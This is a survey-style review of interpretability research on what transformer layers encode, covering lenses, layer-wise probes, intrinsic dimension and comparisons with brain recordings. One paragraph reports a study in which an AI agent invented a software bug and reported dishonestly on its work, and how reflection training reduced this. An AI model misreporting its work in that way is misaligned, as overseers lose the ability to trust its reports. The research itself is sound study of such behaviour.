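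There is a statistical sense in which the lens does forecast. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a study from Alibaba, treat it as an estimate of the average final state from the current position onwards. Call that average $f(h)$. If the states $h$ followed a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma would give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

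The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. If states were normally distributed, averaging small causal effects would therefore give the same matrix as fitting a regression to future states. This weakens the contrast with the tuned lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as correlational. But real states aren't normally distributed, and in Qwen3-8B the mismatch grew towards the early layers. The two lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens is fitted only to the next token. Even a perfect estimate of what usually follows such states wouldn't show that the model predicts it will follow in the text at hand.

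Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of the pairs of positions dominated the average, and that these pairs fell into two groups. In the first, which they call short horizon, a state mainly affects the output at or near its own position. In the second, which they associate with concepts, a few positions affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Using only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the number of places where the lens showed a hidden concept from 18.7 to 22.1 on average, but it didn't help on two-step questions.

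Leaving out each position's effect on its own output made the lens worse both at guessing the next token and at finding hidden concepts. The number of final layers over which the lens kept naming the correct next token fell from 0.94 to 0.63, and the count for hidden concepts fell from 18.7 to 15.0. If the two groups were separate, only the next-token guesses should have got worse. So the lens finds "spider" partly through the same effects that make a model say "spider" straight away. The study covers one model and is unfinished, according to its authors.

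Word lists show why description and prediction are hard to separate here. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a list of animals, the lens soon showed nearly all 80 words on the list, including many the model had not yet reached. When the list switched to colours, colour words dominated after just one colour. The unread animals could be a forecast or simply the way a token-based lens displays the category "animals". With unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of those already read. This favours the second explanation, though a model also couldn't forecast the next words in a random list.

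A method that takes more compute gives a less ambiguous picture. Gurnee and colleagues trained a second model to describe states of Haiku 4.5 in short phrases, and rewarded it only for phrases from which they could rebuild the state. At most positions, the phrases read like continuations of the text. Partway through a line of code that began a loop, for example, one phrase completed the loop. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, many of the phrases were comments on the situation instead. At a date stamp on an email announcing that an AI system would soon be wiped, one phrase was a comparison to Haiku's own deletion, though Haiku generated only "2 hours ago" from that point. The method builds its phrases from states recorded just before particular words, which favours continuations, so the comments are the more surprising result. They suggest that the same layers hold forecasts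 at some positions and descriptions at others.

Training a model as an assistant can shift its inner layers from predicting the next word towards preparing a reply. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and adds that the pain is gone. While Sonnet 4.5 is still reading that sentence, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous". Before assistant training, the lens shows "pain", "now" and "feels" instead. In a set of nine messages about bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also appeared earlier in the trained assistant, although both versions wrote similar replies. An assistant no longer has to predict the user's next word, so the states at those positions can be used to prepare the reply. The words the lens shows there are both judgements about the message and the substance of what the model will say next.

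Gurnee and colleagues used this link to change a model's behaviour. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on the text of an ethical reflection. They then tested it on other tasks without asking it to reflect. In cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" ranked higher in the lens before the model began its report, and removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. Pre-caching could explain how training on the reflection text changed earlier states, but so could circuit sharing, which involves no preparation.

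## What probes find at each depth

A probe can look for any property that a researcher can label, whereas the Jacobian lens can show only content that a token can name. For example, a probe can test whether a noun is the subject of its sentence or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Probes can also follow one property through every layer, which makes them the most direct test of whether abstraction grows steadily with depth.

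### From labelled texts to a curve

In a layer-by-layer study, researchers train a separate probe on the states from each layer and plot accuracy against depth. The model's weights stay fixed. If the labels describe single words, the probe receives the state at the labelled word. If the labels describe whole texts, the researchers first pool the states into one vector by averaging over the tokens or taking the last token's state.

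Since no layer adds information about the text, the curve measures only how easily this type of probe can extract this label at each layer. A peak at layer 12 doesn't mean that the model computed the label there or that it uses the label.

### Grammar first, meaning later

The best-known result of this kind comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Older language software analysed sentences in stages, from parts of speech to grammar to meaning, and the paper used eight labelling tasks from those stages. The probes received only the states at the labelled words, so if a probe could identify "Toronto" as a sports team, the state at "Toronto" must already have contained information from the context.

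They located each task in two ways. One probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights, which indicate the layers it found most useful. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the *expected layer* of a task is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}} .$$

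If layer 2 adds 10 points, layer 8 adds 5 and no other layer helps, the expected layer is (2 × 10 + 8 × 5) / 15 = 4.

Parts of speech came first by both methods, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about semantic relations was spread across almost the whole network.

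This order holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified Toronto as a place. They reclassified it as an organisation only after identifying it as the thing that got "smoked", so they identified its role in the sentence before the simpler matter of what type of name it was. For many examples, the early layers are also enough. A probe identified 89% of parts of speech from the embeddings alone, and on many tasks the first seven of BERT's 24 layers brought the largest improvements. Tenney and colleagues attribute these early successes to shortcuts based on shallow statistics.

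*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, although no single layer held everything a task needed. The cause of the order is disputed. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021), Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend reproduced the original results on the 12-layer BERT but pointed out that the tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A pronoun may refer to a noun twenty words back, while the name of a city is one or two words long. On several tasks, examples that spanned more words had a later expected layer.

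Differences in span can even reverse the order of two tasks. Within every range of lengths, the probes resolved grammatical dependencies at lower layers than names. But dependencies appear to come later if those in the test set span nine words or more and the names span three to five. By varying the lengths separately for seven tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain only 196 of the 5,040 possible orders, so the tasks must differ in more than length. However, the published order partly reflects how far information had to travel rather than how abstract it is.

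### What the probe learns by itself

The probe's own learning can also distort a curve. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representations it is given. For example, a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb by recognising the word, without using anything the model has computed about the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

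Their remedy, the control task, is the random-label check that Barez and colleagues also recommend. Each word keeps the same random label throughout the dataset, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, meaning that their accuracy fell further when each word was given an arbitrary label instead. A study comparing layers needs this control at every layer, because a probe can memorise words more easily where a state still clearly identifies its own token. Raw accuracy may therefore overstate what those layers encode.

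Control tasks also have a weakness. They assume that a state can't contain the random labels, but a state that identifies its word contains everything needed to look up that word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains the labels by prompting the model itself. The method scored about 94% on parts of speech but also 74% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Because the method uses the whole model, it may be good at looking up the random labels.

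A control is therefore most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written-out chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

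### Do the middle layers beat the last one?

Unlike BERT, the models behind chat assistants process text only from left to right. Skean and colleagues compared BERT, the decoder-only transformers Pythia and Llama 3, versions of Llama 3 adapted to represent whole texts, and Mamba, which carries a running summary from token to token instead of using attention. They took an embedding of each text from every layer, where an embedding is a single vector that represents the whole text.

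The test used 32 English tasks from a public collection, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten tasks classify texts, for example by what a bank customer wants. Nine compare the meanings of two sentences, six group texts into clusters, four reorder search results, and three check whether two texts match. On nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores inflates the improvement, so 2% is weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to produce 16%.

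To find out what distinguishes the good layers, Skean and colleagues computed seven measures that don't use the task labels. *Prompt entropy* describes how varied the states within one text are. Let the rows of a matrix $Z$ be the states of the text's tokens, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$. Then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

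$S$ is zero if all the tokens have the same state, and reaches its maximum of $\log n$ if $n$ tokens have states of equal length at right angles to each other. *Dataset entropy* applies the same formula to the average states of many texts, and *effective rank* is a related count of the directions in use. *Curvature* is the average angle by which the path of states turns from one token to the next. The other three, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, test whether two copies of a text with different typing errors stay close together compared with other texts.

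All the measures correlated strongly with task performance across the layers of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. This is weaker support than it seems, because any two curves that bend in the middle of the same network will correlate. Stability under typing errors is also weak evidence of abstraction, because it doesn't require recognising a paraphrase.

The entropy curves depended on the model's architecture. In Pythia, entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepened with training and model size. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. The middle layers of BERT and Mamba also did better than their last layers, so the middle layers' advantage doesn't require a dip in entropy.

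Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training models to predict what comes next. As evidence, they tested five image transformers on recognising photographs. In AIM, which predicts an image one patch at a time, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where entropy dipped. The other four had different training targets, and their accuracy rose until the last layer.

An alternative explanation is that the last layers of any network specialise in the target it was trained on. On this account, a language model's last layer does worse on topic or sentiment because its training target is the next token, not because the layer is poor in general. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed an image model before and after training it further on the images and labels of the probing task. Before this training, the middle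 layers did best if the images were very different from those the model had learned from. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer. The researchers also found that the best layer to probe moved earlier as photographs became more distorted, even though the training target was the same.

### A valley where others find a peak

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage at mid-depth and found the opposite. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without training to follow instructions, and two models trained to produce embeddings.

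One of their tests separates meaning from wording. Each item has an anchor sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. For the anchor "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the distractor changes "open" to "closed". A layer succeeds on an item if the distance $D$ between anchor and paraphrase is smaller than both distances to the distractor:

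$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\,D(p,d)\}.$$

Failures occurred at every depth. With averaged states, success often dipped in the middle layers, and only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed a colour, a size or who did what to whom. Shared words also distort BERTScore, a popular measure of summary quality that compares states from a deep layer of a language model. In 64% of 500 cases, a text that reused an article's words to say something unrelated scored at least as high as the real summary.

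Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to name the token at each position. This was easy in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, somewhat easier again later, and harder once more near the end. The middle layers also captured meaning poorly, as measured by MTEB's classification, retrieval and sentence similarity tasks. Performance on these tasks rose at first, fell at 40 to 60% of the way through the network, and then recovered. It usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Clustering and reranking showed no such drop.

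Both studies find that the last layer often isn't the best, so they disagree mainly about the layers near the middle. The choice of tasks explains little of this disagreement, because Skean and colleagues also used all three classification tasks on which Rizwan and colleagues found the valley. But ten of the 32 tasks Skean and colleagues used were clustering or reranking, which would make a valley shallower in the average across tasks.

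The choice of models doesn't explain the conflicting results either. In November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues reported more than 54,000 probing runs on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. For Llama 3 and Gemma 3, the best depth was near 50%, where the other study found a valley in models from the same families.

Odonnat and colleagues got this result by reading the states after the normalisation that precedes the feed-forward block. Most studies read the residual stream at the end of each layer. When they did the same, accuracy at 60% depth was between 1.1 points below and 1.3 points above that of the last layer. At the same depth, reading after the normalisation gave accuracy 2.0 to 3.5 points higher (2.4 on average) than the standard reading of the last layer.

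Normalisation may help so much because it gives the vectors at different tokens similar lengths, so a few very long ones can't dominate the pooled average. Odonnat and colleagues also leave out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, which often have unusual states. Rizwan and colleagues average the ordinary models' states without rescaling them first. For their embedding models, they use only the last token, and performance at mid-depth mostly levelled off or rose slowly instead of falling. If long vectors at a few tokens cause the mid-depth dip, rescaling each vector before averaging should remove it.

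The two sets of results also conflict on what low entropy means. Skean and colleagues associate the dip in entropy with the best representations, whereas Rizwan and colleagues find the weakest ones around the dip and better ones after entropy has risen. Together with the results for BERT, this conflict suggests that compression is a poor indicator of meaning. Researchers have also measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer's states, a different aspect of their geometry.

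### Simple, complex and distant properties

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on "concept depth" as showing that shallow layers can handle simple tasks, while complex abstractions need deeper layers. The paper's own method, which selects and combines several layers for each task, did better than using the last layer alone. This suggests that useful information is spread across different depths.

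*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) used very short texts so that the properties being probed would differ mainly in how many objects they involve. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, features of one object, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects, such as a church and an organ, were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between four objects in layers 10 to 15. In the hardest version, the probe had to distinguish "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from a version with the last two nouns swapped. Both halves of the swapped sentence still contain a related pair, so the error can be detected only by comparing the halves. The gap between relations and analogies was small, and so were the datasets (60 word pairs and 50 analogies).

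Bogdan then added about 100 words of identical filler after each text and read the states at the filler's last word. The same simple properties now peaked in deeper layers, although they were no more abstract than before. The shift came from the added distance, an effect that Slobodkin and colleagues had already found in BERT. Depth seems to reflect both how many things the model has to combine and how far information has to travel.

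A larger model, an 80-layer Llama 3.3, departed from the pattern in another way. The readability of relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that the model may first process the local phrase and then the wider context, or may update the local result using that context, but calls both ideas speculation.

These results also depend on how one defines "abstract". Bogdan ranks properties by the number of objects involved. If we instead rank them by how many changes of wording they survive, "edible" is already quite abstract, because it applies equally to an apple, a pear and the French "pomme", yet it peaks near the start of the network. A probe can often classify a bank customer's message from words such as "lost" and "card", so a good score on a topic label doesn't require much abstraction. A fairer test varies wording and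 meaning independently, as the items with paraphrases and distractors do. But that test compares distances between whole vectors, which mostly reflect the directions with the largest variation. A layer could fail it and still hold the meaning in a few directions that a trained probe would find.

### Content that later layers bury

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) separated meaning from the form of the answer. They showed vision-language models a picture and ten possible labels, each with a letter, and shuffled the letters between questions, so "dog" might be A in one question and D in the next. At each layer, they took the state at the prompt's last token and calculated what share of its nearest neighbours came from pictures of the same class.

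In three models, this share reached about 0.9 at 40 to 50% depth, then fell below 0.4 as the states regrouped by the letter of the correct answer. At that point, the state for a dog labelled A was closer to the state for a cat labelled A than to the state for a dog labelled D. On other multiple-choice questions, a linear probe came close to the model's full accuracy around the middle of the network, while the logit lens caught up only in later layers, so the answer was readable well before it was in a form the unembedding could use.

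The later layers may still encode the class despite the drop to 0.4, since a linear probe might find it even after the neighbours have changed. Palacios and colleagues also tested whether the models rely on the middle layers. They blocked the flow of information from image to text over a few layers, which did the most damage in the early to middle layers and almost none at the end. These results are what one would expect from feature building.

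In letter counting, the late layers interfere with the correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 answered "1" almost every time. Yet linear probes could read the count from early and middle layers. The researchers used no control task, but they guarded against memorisation by testing each probe only on words absent from its training set.

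The probes may have done the counting themselves, so their success doesn't prove that the model counted. To find out what the later layers do, Datta and colleagues copied the outputs of single components between runs with different answers. The feed-forward blocks of the last two layers, and sometimes attention heads in the last layer, reduced the score of the correct number relative to the wrong ones. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had the same problem. In this case, some information about the right answer reaches the late layers, which override it, perhaps because "1" is a more common continuation.

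### What "progressively" gets right

For short texts, features of single objects peak in readability first, then relations, then analogies, which is roughly the order that "progressively more abstract" implies. But single-object features, relations and picture classes all become harder to read after their peaks, at least with the methods used in these studies, so the layers do not seem to add new content while keeping everything earlier equally readable. The identity of the input token fades and then partly returns. Sensitivity to meaning rather than wording improves towards the later layers, with a pause or a dip on the way. The last layers most clearly gain an answer in the format of the output, which is a gain in specificity rather than abstraction.

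Nearly all the labels in these studies describe something the model has already read, so the curves can't show whether a layer is building features or predicting abstract content. To tell the two apart, researchers have to train probes on labels for text the model has not yet reached.

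## Dimensionality of the layers and comparison with brain recordings

Probes find only properties that someone thought to label. Researchers have also compared layers in two ways that need no labels. They measure the shape that a layer's states form across thousands of texts, and they test how well the states predict the brain activity of people who hear or read the same words. The middle layers stand out in both comparisons.

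### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's states is the number of independent directions in which they vary. A curved sheet of paper hanging in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. The states of a layer can form a similar surface. Each state may consist of 4,096 numbers, but if those numbers depend on one another, the states vary in far fewer independent directions.

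It can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring states. If points lie evenly on a surface of dimension $d$, the number of points within a distance $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^d$. There are twice as many points within reach of the $2k$-th nearest neighbour as within reach of the $k$-th, so the two distances have a ratio of about

$$\mu = \frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}.$$

On a line, the distance doubles. On a sheet it grows by 41%, and in ten dimensions by only 7%.

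*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* uses an estimator called GRIDE, which works with the exact distribution of these ratios. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, it is

$$f(\mu) \propto \frac{d}{\mu}\,u^{k}\,(1-u)^{k-1}, \qquad u = \mu^{-d}.$$

GRIDE picks the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. For $k=1$, that is simply 1 divided by the average of $\ln\mu$.

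The choice of $k$ matters because the estimated dimension depends on the scale at which the data is examined. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, looks three-dimensional both under a microscope, where its thickness is visible, and from across the room, where it looks like a ball. The researchers therefore tried many values of $k$ and used one, usually between 16 and 128, around which the estimate stayed roughly constant. Halving or doubling it hardly changed the curves.

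Linear measures count straight directions, so they would give the curved sheet three dimensions. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) found in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* that one such measure generally rises with depth in Pythia-6.9B, while the intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle. Skean and colleagues found that entropy dips at mid-depth in Pythia. This is compatible with a peak in intrinsic dimension because their entropy is also a linear measure, and it describes the variation among tokens within one text, whereas the intrinsic dimension describes the variation between texts.

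### The peak and what goes with it

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* compares five 32-layer models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. The researchers took 20-word passages from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile (a collection of web text, books and code). They recorded the state at each passage's last token, the only position that can draw on the whole passage.

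The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, compared with the 4,096 dimensions available. In four of the models, it started to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo.

When the words of the corpora were shuffled, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffled text has the same word frequencies and is harder to predict, so the peak depends on structure that the model has learned to recognise, not just on variety in the input. In Pythia, the peak was absent before training and grew during training.

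Probes linked the peak to a change in content. As dimensionality rose towards the peak, the probes recovered less information about the passage's length and which words it contained, although information about the words partly returned later. Other probes tested for two swapped neighbouring words, a word replaced with a random one, or two clauses in reversed order. Their accuracy reached its maximum, or came close, within the peak and then stayed about level. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments showed the same pattern. This plateau is evidence against the claim that content becomes more abstract with every layer, at least for the properties these tests cover.

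The researchers also compared layers by their neighbours. For each of $N$ texts, they found the nearest other text in layer $A$ and looked up its rank among the text's neighbours in layer $B$. The *information imbalance* is

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N}\times(\text{average rank in } B).$$

A value near 0 means that neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and a value near 1 means that neighbours in $A$ don't predict neighbours in $B$. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1, which the researchers treated as the upper limit for a close match.

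Texts that were close together at the peak in dimensionality were often far apart in the first layer, so the model was no longer grouping them by their surface form. The peak layers of different models matched one another closely, but they did not predict the other models' later layers well. If middle layers mainly held guesses at the next token, we would expect models to agree most near the output, where they all have the same task. Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the weak prediction of later layers, since each model has to prepare its output for its own set of tokens.

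Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. The rank correlation between where the peak began and the average prediction error was 0.65. The researchers suggest that a model that finishes its analysis sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. However, the 15 data points come from only five models.

Such results depend heavily on method, as the paper's comparison with earlier work shows. Valeriani and colleagues had found that dimensionality in a language model peaked early and then fell into a valley, where they placed the crucial semantic content. They averaged the states of all tokens and classified texts by their nearest neighbours, while the later paper used the last token and trained probes. Studies of layer quality reached different conclusions about the middle layers for similar reasons.

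The peak in dimensionality, like the probing curves, doesn't show whether the analysis concerns past or future text. Shuffling a passage destroys both its meaning and any basis for predicting how it continues, so it doesn't separate these possibilities either.

### Predicting brain activity from a layer

In a brain encoding study, people listen to a story in a scanner while a model reads the transcript. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers then fit a linear map from the model's states at one layer to the activity of each voxel. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, choose the weights $w$ that minimise

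$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the model's states, $y$ is the voxel's activity, and the second term keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. The *brain score* is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on material that the researchers held out when fitting the map. Studies of stories also include delays of several seconds, because blood flow responds slowly.

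The scores look low, partly because brain scans are noisy. In one large study, GPT-2's highest average score was 0.23, about 60% of the maximum possible given the noise, as estimated from how well other listeners' brain activity could be used to predict the same activity.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies and finds that middle layers usually match brain activity best, though the exact depth varies. OPT models match best about three quarters of the way through, while LLaMA models peak early and then decline slowly. In the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, the match improves up to the last layer.

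Some of the scores may come from the length of the vectors, since a longer vector gives the linear map more features to use. To correct for this, Lin and colleagues, whose work the review covers, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size. After the correction, larger models no longer matched the brain better than smaller ones. Layers of the same model have vectors of equal length, so vector length doesn't explain why the middle layers do best.

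### Predictive coding

One explanation for the match is that brains and language models both predict. According to the theory of *predictive coding*, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below it, and the lower level sends back the error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity. *Predictive processing increases intelligibility of acoustically distorted speech* describes this exchange in hearing. Someone who hears "She poured the tea into a porcelain" might expect "cup", and a lower level would then predict the sounds of that word. If the speaker says "vase", the lower level sends the error upwards, which corrects the expectation.

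A transformer has no such local error signals. Layer 20 sends nothing down to layer 10, and when "vase" arrives instead of "cup", no built-in step compares the two. A later position could use attention to compare the new word with the earlier state, but the architecture doesn't require it. Training calculates an error, but only at the output, and the model doesn't calculate it when it merely processes or generates text. A transformer could therefore resemble the brain in what it predicts, but it doesn't carry out predictive coding in the strict sense.

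Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for predictions beyond the next word. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories and the states of layer 8 of a 12-layer GPT-2. They added a "forecast window", the states at seven later words, to the state at the current word and measured how much the brain score improved. The gain was largest when the window ended eight words (about three seconds) ahead, and averaged 23%.

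The best forecast distance was slightly longer for frontal areas than for areas of the temporal lobe, by 0.9 words in one comparison. States from deeper layers of GPT-2 worked better as forecasts for higher-level regions. Caucheteux and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning by generating ten continuations with the same grammar as the real one and averaging their states. Forecasts of grammar helped most up to five words ahead, and forecasts of meaning up to eight. They conclude that the brain predicts at several levels and timescales at once.

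They then trained GPT-2 further to predict both the next word and the original model's layer-8 state eight words ahead. This raised the brain score by just over 2% in some frontal and parietal regions. They changed only the training target and added no connections from higher to lower layers, though they describe the result as a predictive coding architecture.

If they are right, GPT-2's middle layers lack a good forecast, because a state that already held one would gain little from the window. However, the window worked almost as well when it contained words that GPT-2 had generated. Those words depend only on the text so far and on chance, so they can't add information about the real continuation. They can only make something implicit in the text easier for a linear map to read. That something might be a forecast, but states at the generated words also attend to the earlier text, so some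 of the gain could come from further processing of what the listener has already heard.

### Useful features without prediction

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models match the brain because next-word training is a good way to find broadly useful features of language. They compared 97 representations from word embeddings, GPT-2, BERT, translation systems and other models. Representations that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.85). But brain scores correlated just as well (0.86) with how general a representation was, measured by how well a 20-number summary of it predicted the other representations.

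They also measured how well each representation predicted the states of an English-to-German translation model. This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with brain scores, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. The reasoning that supports predictive coding would therefore also imply that the brain understands English by translating it into German.

In the small GPT-2, layer 9 had the best brain score, but layer 12, the last, was better at predicting the next word. Antonello and Huth checked whether layer 12 could explain any brain activity that layer 9 could not, and found none anywhere in the cortex. This is a reason to doubt that any part of the brain encodes next-word predictions in a form similar to layer 12's, because layer 12 should then have had some advantage there.

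This is good evidence that next-word prediction doesn't explain the match. It is much weaker evidence against an explanation based on more abstract predictions, which the middle layers might hold and the last layer might have turned into a choice of word. Antonello and Huth consider such conceptual prediction plausible, but object that nobody has defined it precisely enough to say what would refute it. They don't claim to have ruled out prediction in the brain.

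Recordings from just before a word offer a more direct test. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes in patients' brains and found that the embedding of an upcoming word predicted neural activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. But after a listener hears "Statue of", their brain activity may correlate with "Liberty" only because neighbouring words are related.

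*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the brain with two systems that can't predict, one representing only the current word and the other only the sound. Both seemed to encode the next word in advance, as the brain had. Removing the overlap between neighbouring words, the usual correction, didn't solve the problem. Antonello's commentary, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026), concludes that encoding studies are correlational and that experiments that intervene are needed. A similar problem arises when a probe works out the next word from facts about the past. Dependencies in the stimulus could also affect the forecast windows, although they don't obviously explain why the best distance differs between brain regions.

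### Dimension, brain scores and prediction

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, combined both methods. They propose a version of feature building with two phases, abstraction and then prediction. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the brain score was highest at layer 17, where the prediction error of a tuned lens also began to fall sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia. Intrinsic dimension and brain score were strongly correlated across the layers of each of four models, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96.

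The 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues covered six language models and three speech models. It used fMRI from three people and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine others, which track activity much more closely in time than fMRI does. The table gives the depth of each peak in the language models as a percentage of the number of layers.

| Model | Intrinsic dimension | Brain score, fMRI | Brain score, electrodes |
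|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| OPT-1.3B | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| OPT-13B | 63% | 73% | 60% |
| Pythia-160M | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Pythia-410M | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 41% | 44% | 34% |

The peaks lie close together, while the last layer always predicts the next token best. Both studies also report that the most predictive and most brain-like layers get further apart as models improve. The electrode data fit this, because the most brain-like layer comes relatively earlier in larger models of both families, but in the fMRI data it comes slightly later as OPT models grow.

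To compare the two explanations, Cheng and colleagues fitted a statistical model with both dimension and next-token error as predictors. For fMRI, a one-standard-deviation increase in dimension was associated with a 0.63 increase in brain score, and next-token error added nothing. For the electrode recordings, both mattered, but dimension had about four times the effect. Dimension has a clearer advantage in Pythia than in the two larger OPT models, where next-token error tracked the fMRI scores about as closely as dimension did.

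These are correlations between quantities that rise and fall across the same layers, so the researchers also tried changing the quantities. They took WavLM-base-plus, a speech model whose brain scores mostly reflected low-level sound, and trained its ninth layer to predict fMRI responses. Its brain score rose, as did its intrinsic dimension and the accuracy with which a linear map could recover word meanings.

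Next, they raised the dimension without adding any knowledge of language. They gave each word a random vector and passed it through random waves to produce features of increasing dimension. The brain score levelled off at about 0.04, even when the features had a higher dimension than the trained models' best layers, which scored above 0.1. High dimension alone therefore doesn't produce a good match with brain recordings.

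A third experiment suggests that a better match to brain recordings doesn't require higher dimension either. When the researchers trained the same WavLM layer to predict the states of Llama 3 8B, its brain score and its information about meaning increased, but its dimension didn't. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that high dimension is necessary for a good match. High dimension seems to be a side effect of learning many features, some of which the brain also responds to. None of these experiments directly changed the dimension of a text model's layers, which would be the best test of whether the peak matters for the model's predictions.

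### What a match with the brain can show

A good brain score shows that a linear map can extract information related to brain activity from a layer. Like a probe's accuracy, it doesn't show that the model uses that information. It also doesn't show that the brain and the model compute the information in the same way. A brain score is harder to interpret than a probe's accuracy on a labelled property, because researchers often don't know what a given voxel responds to.

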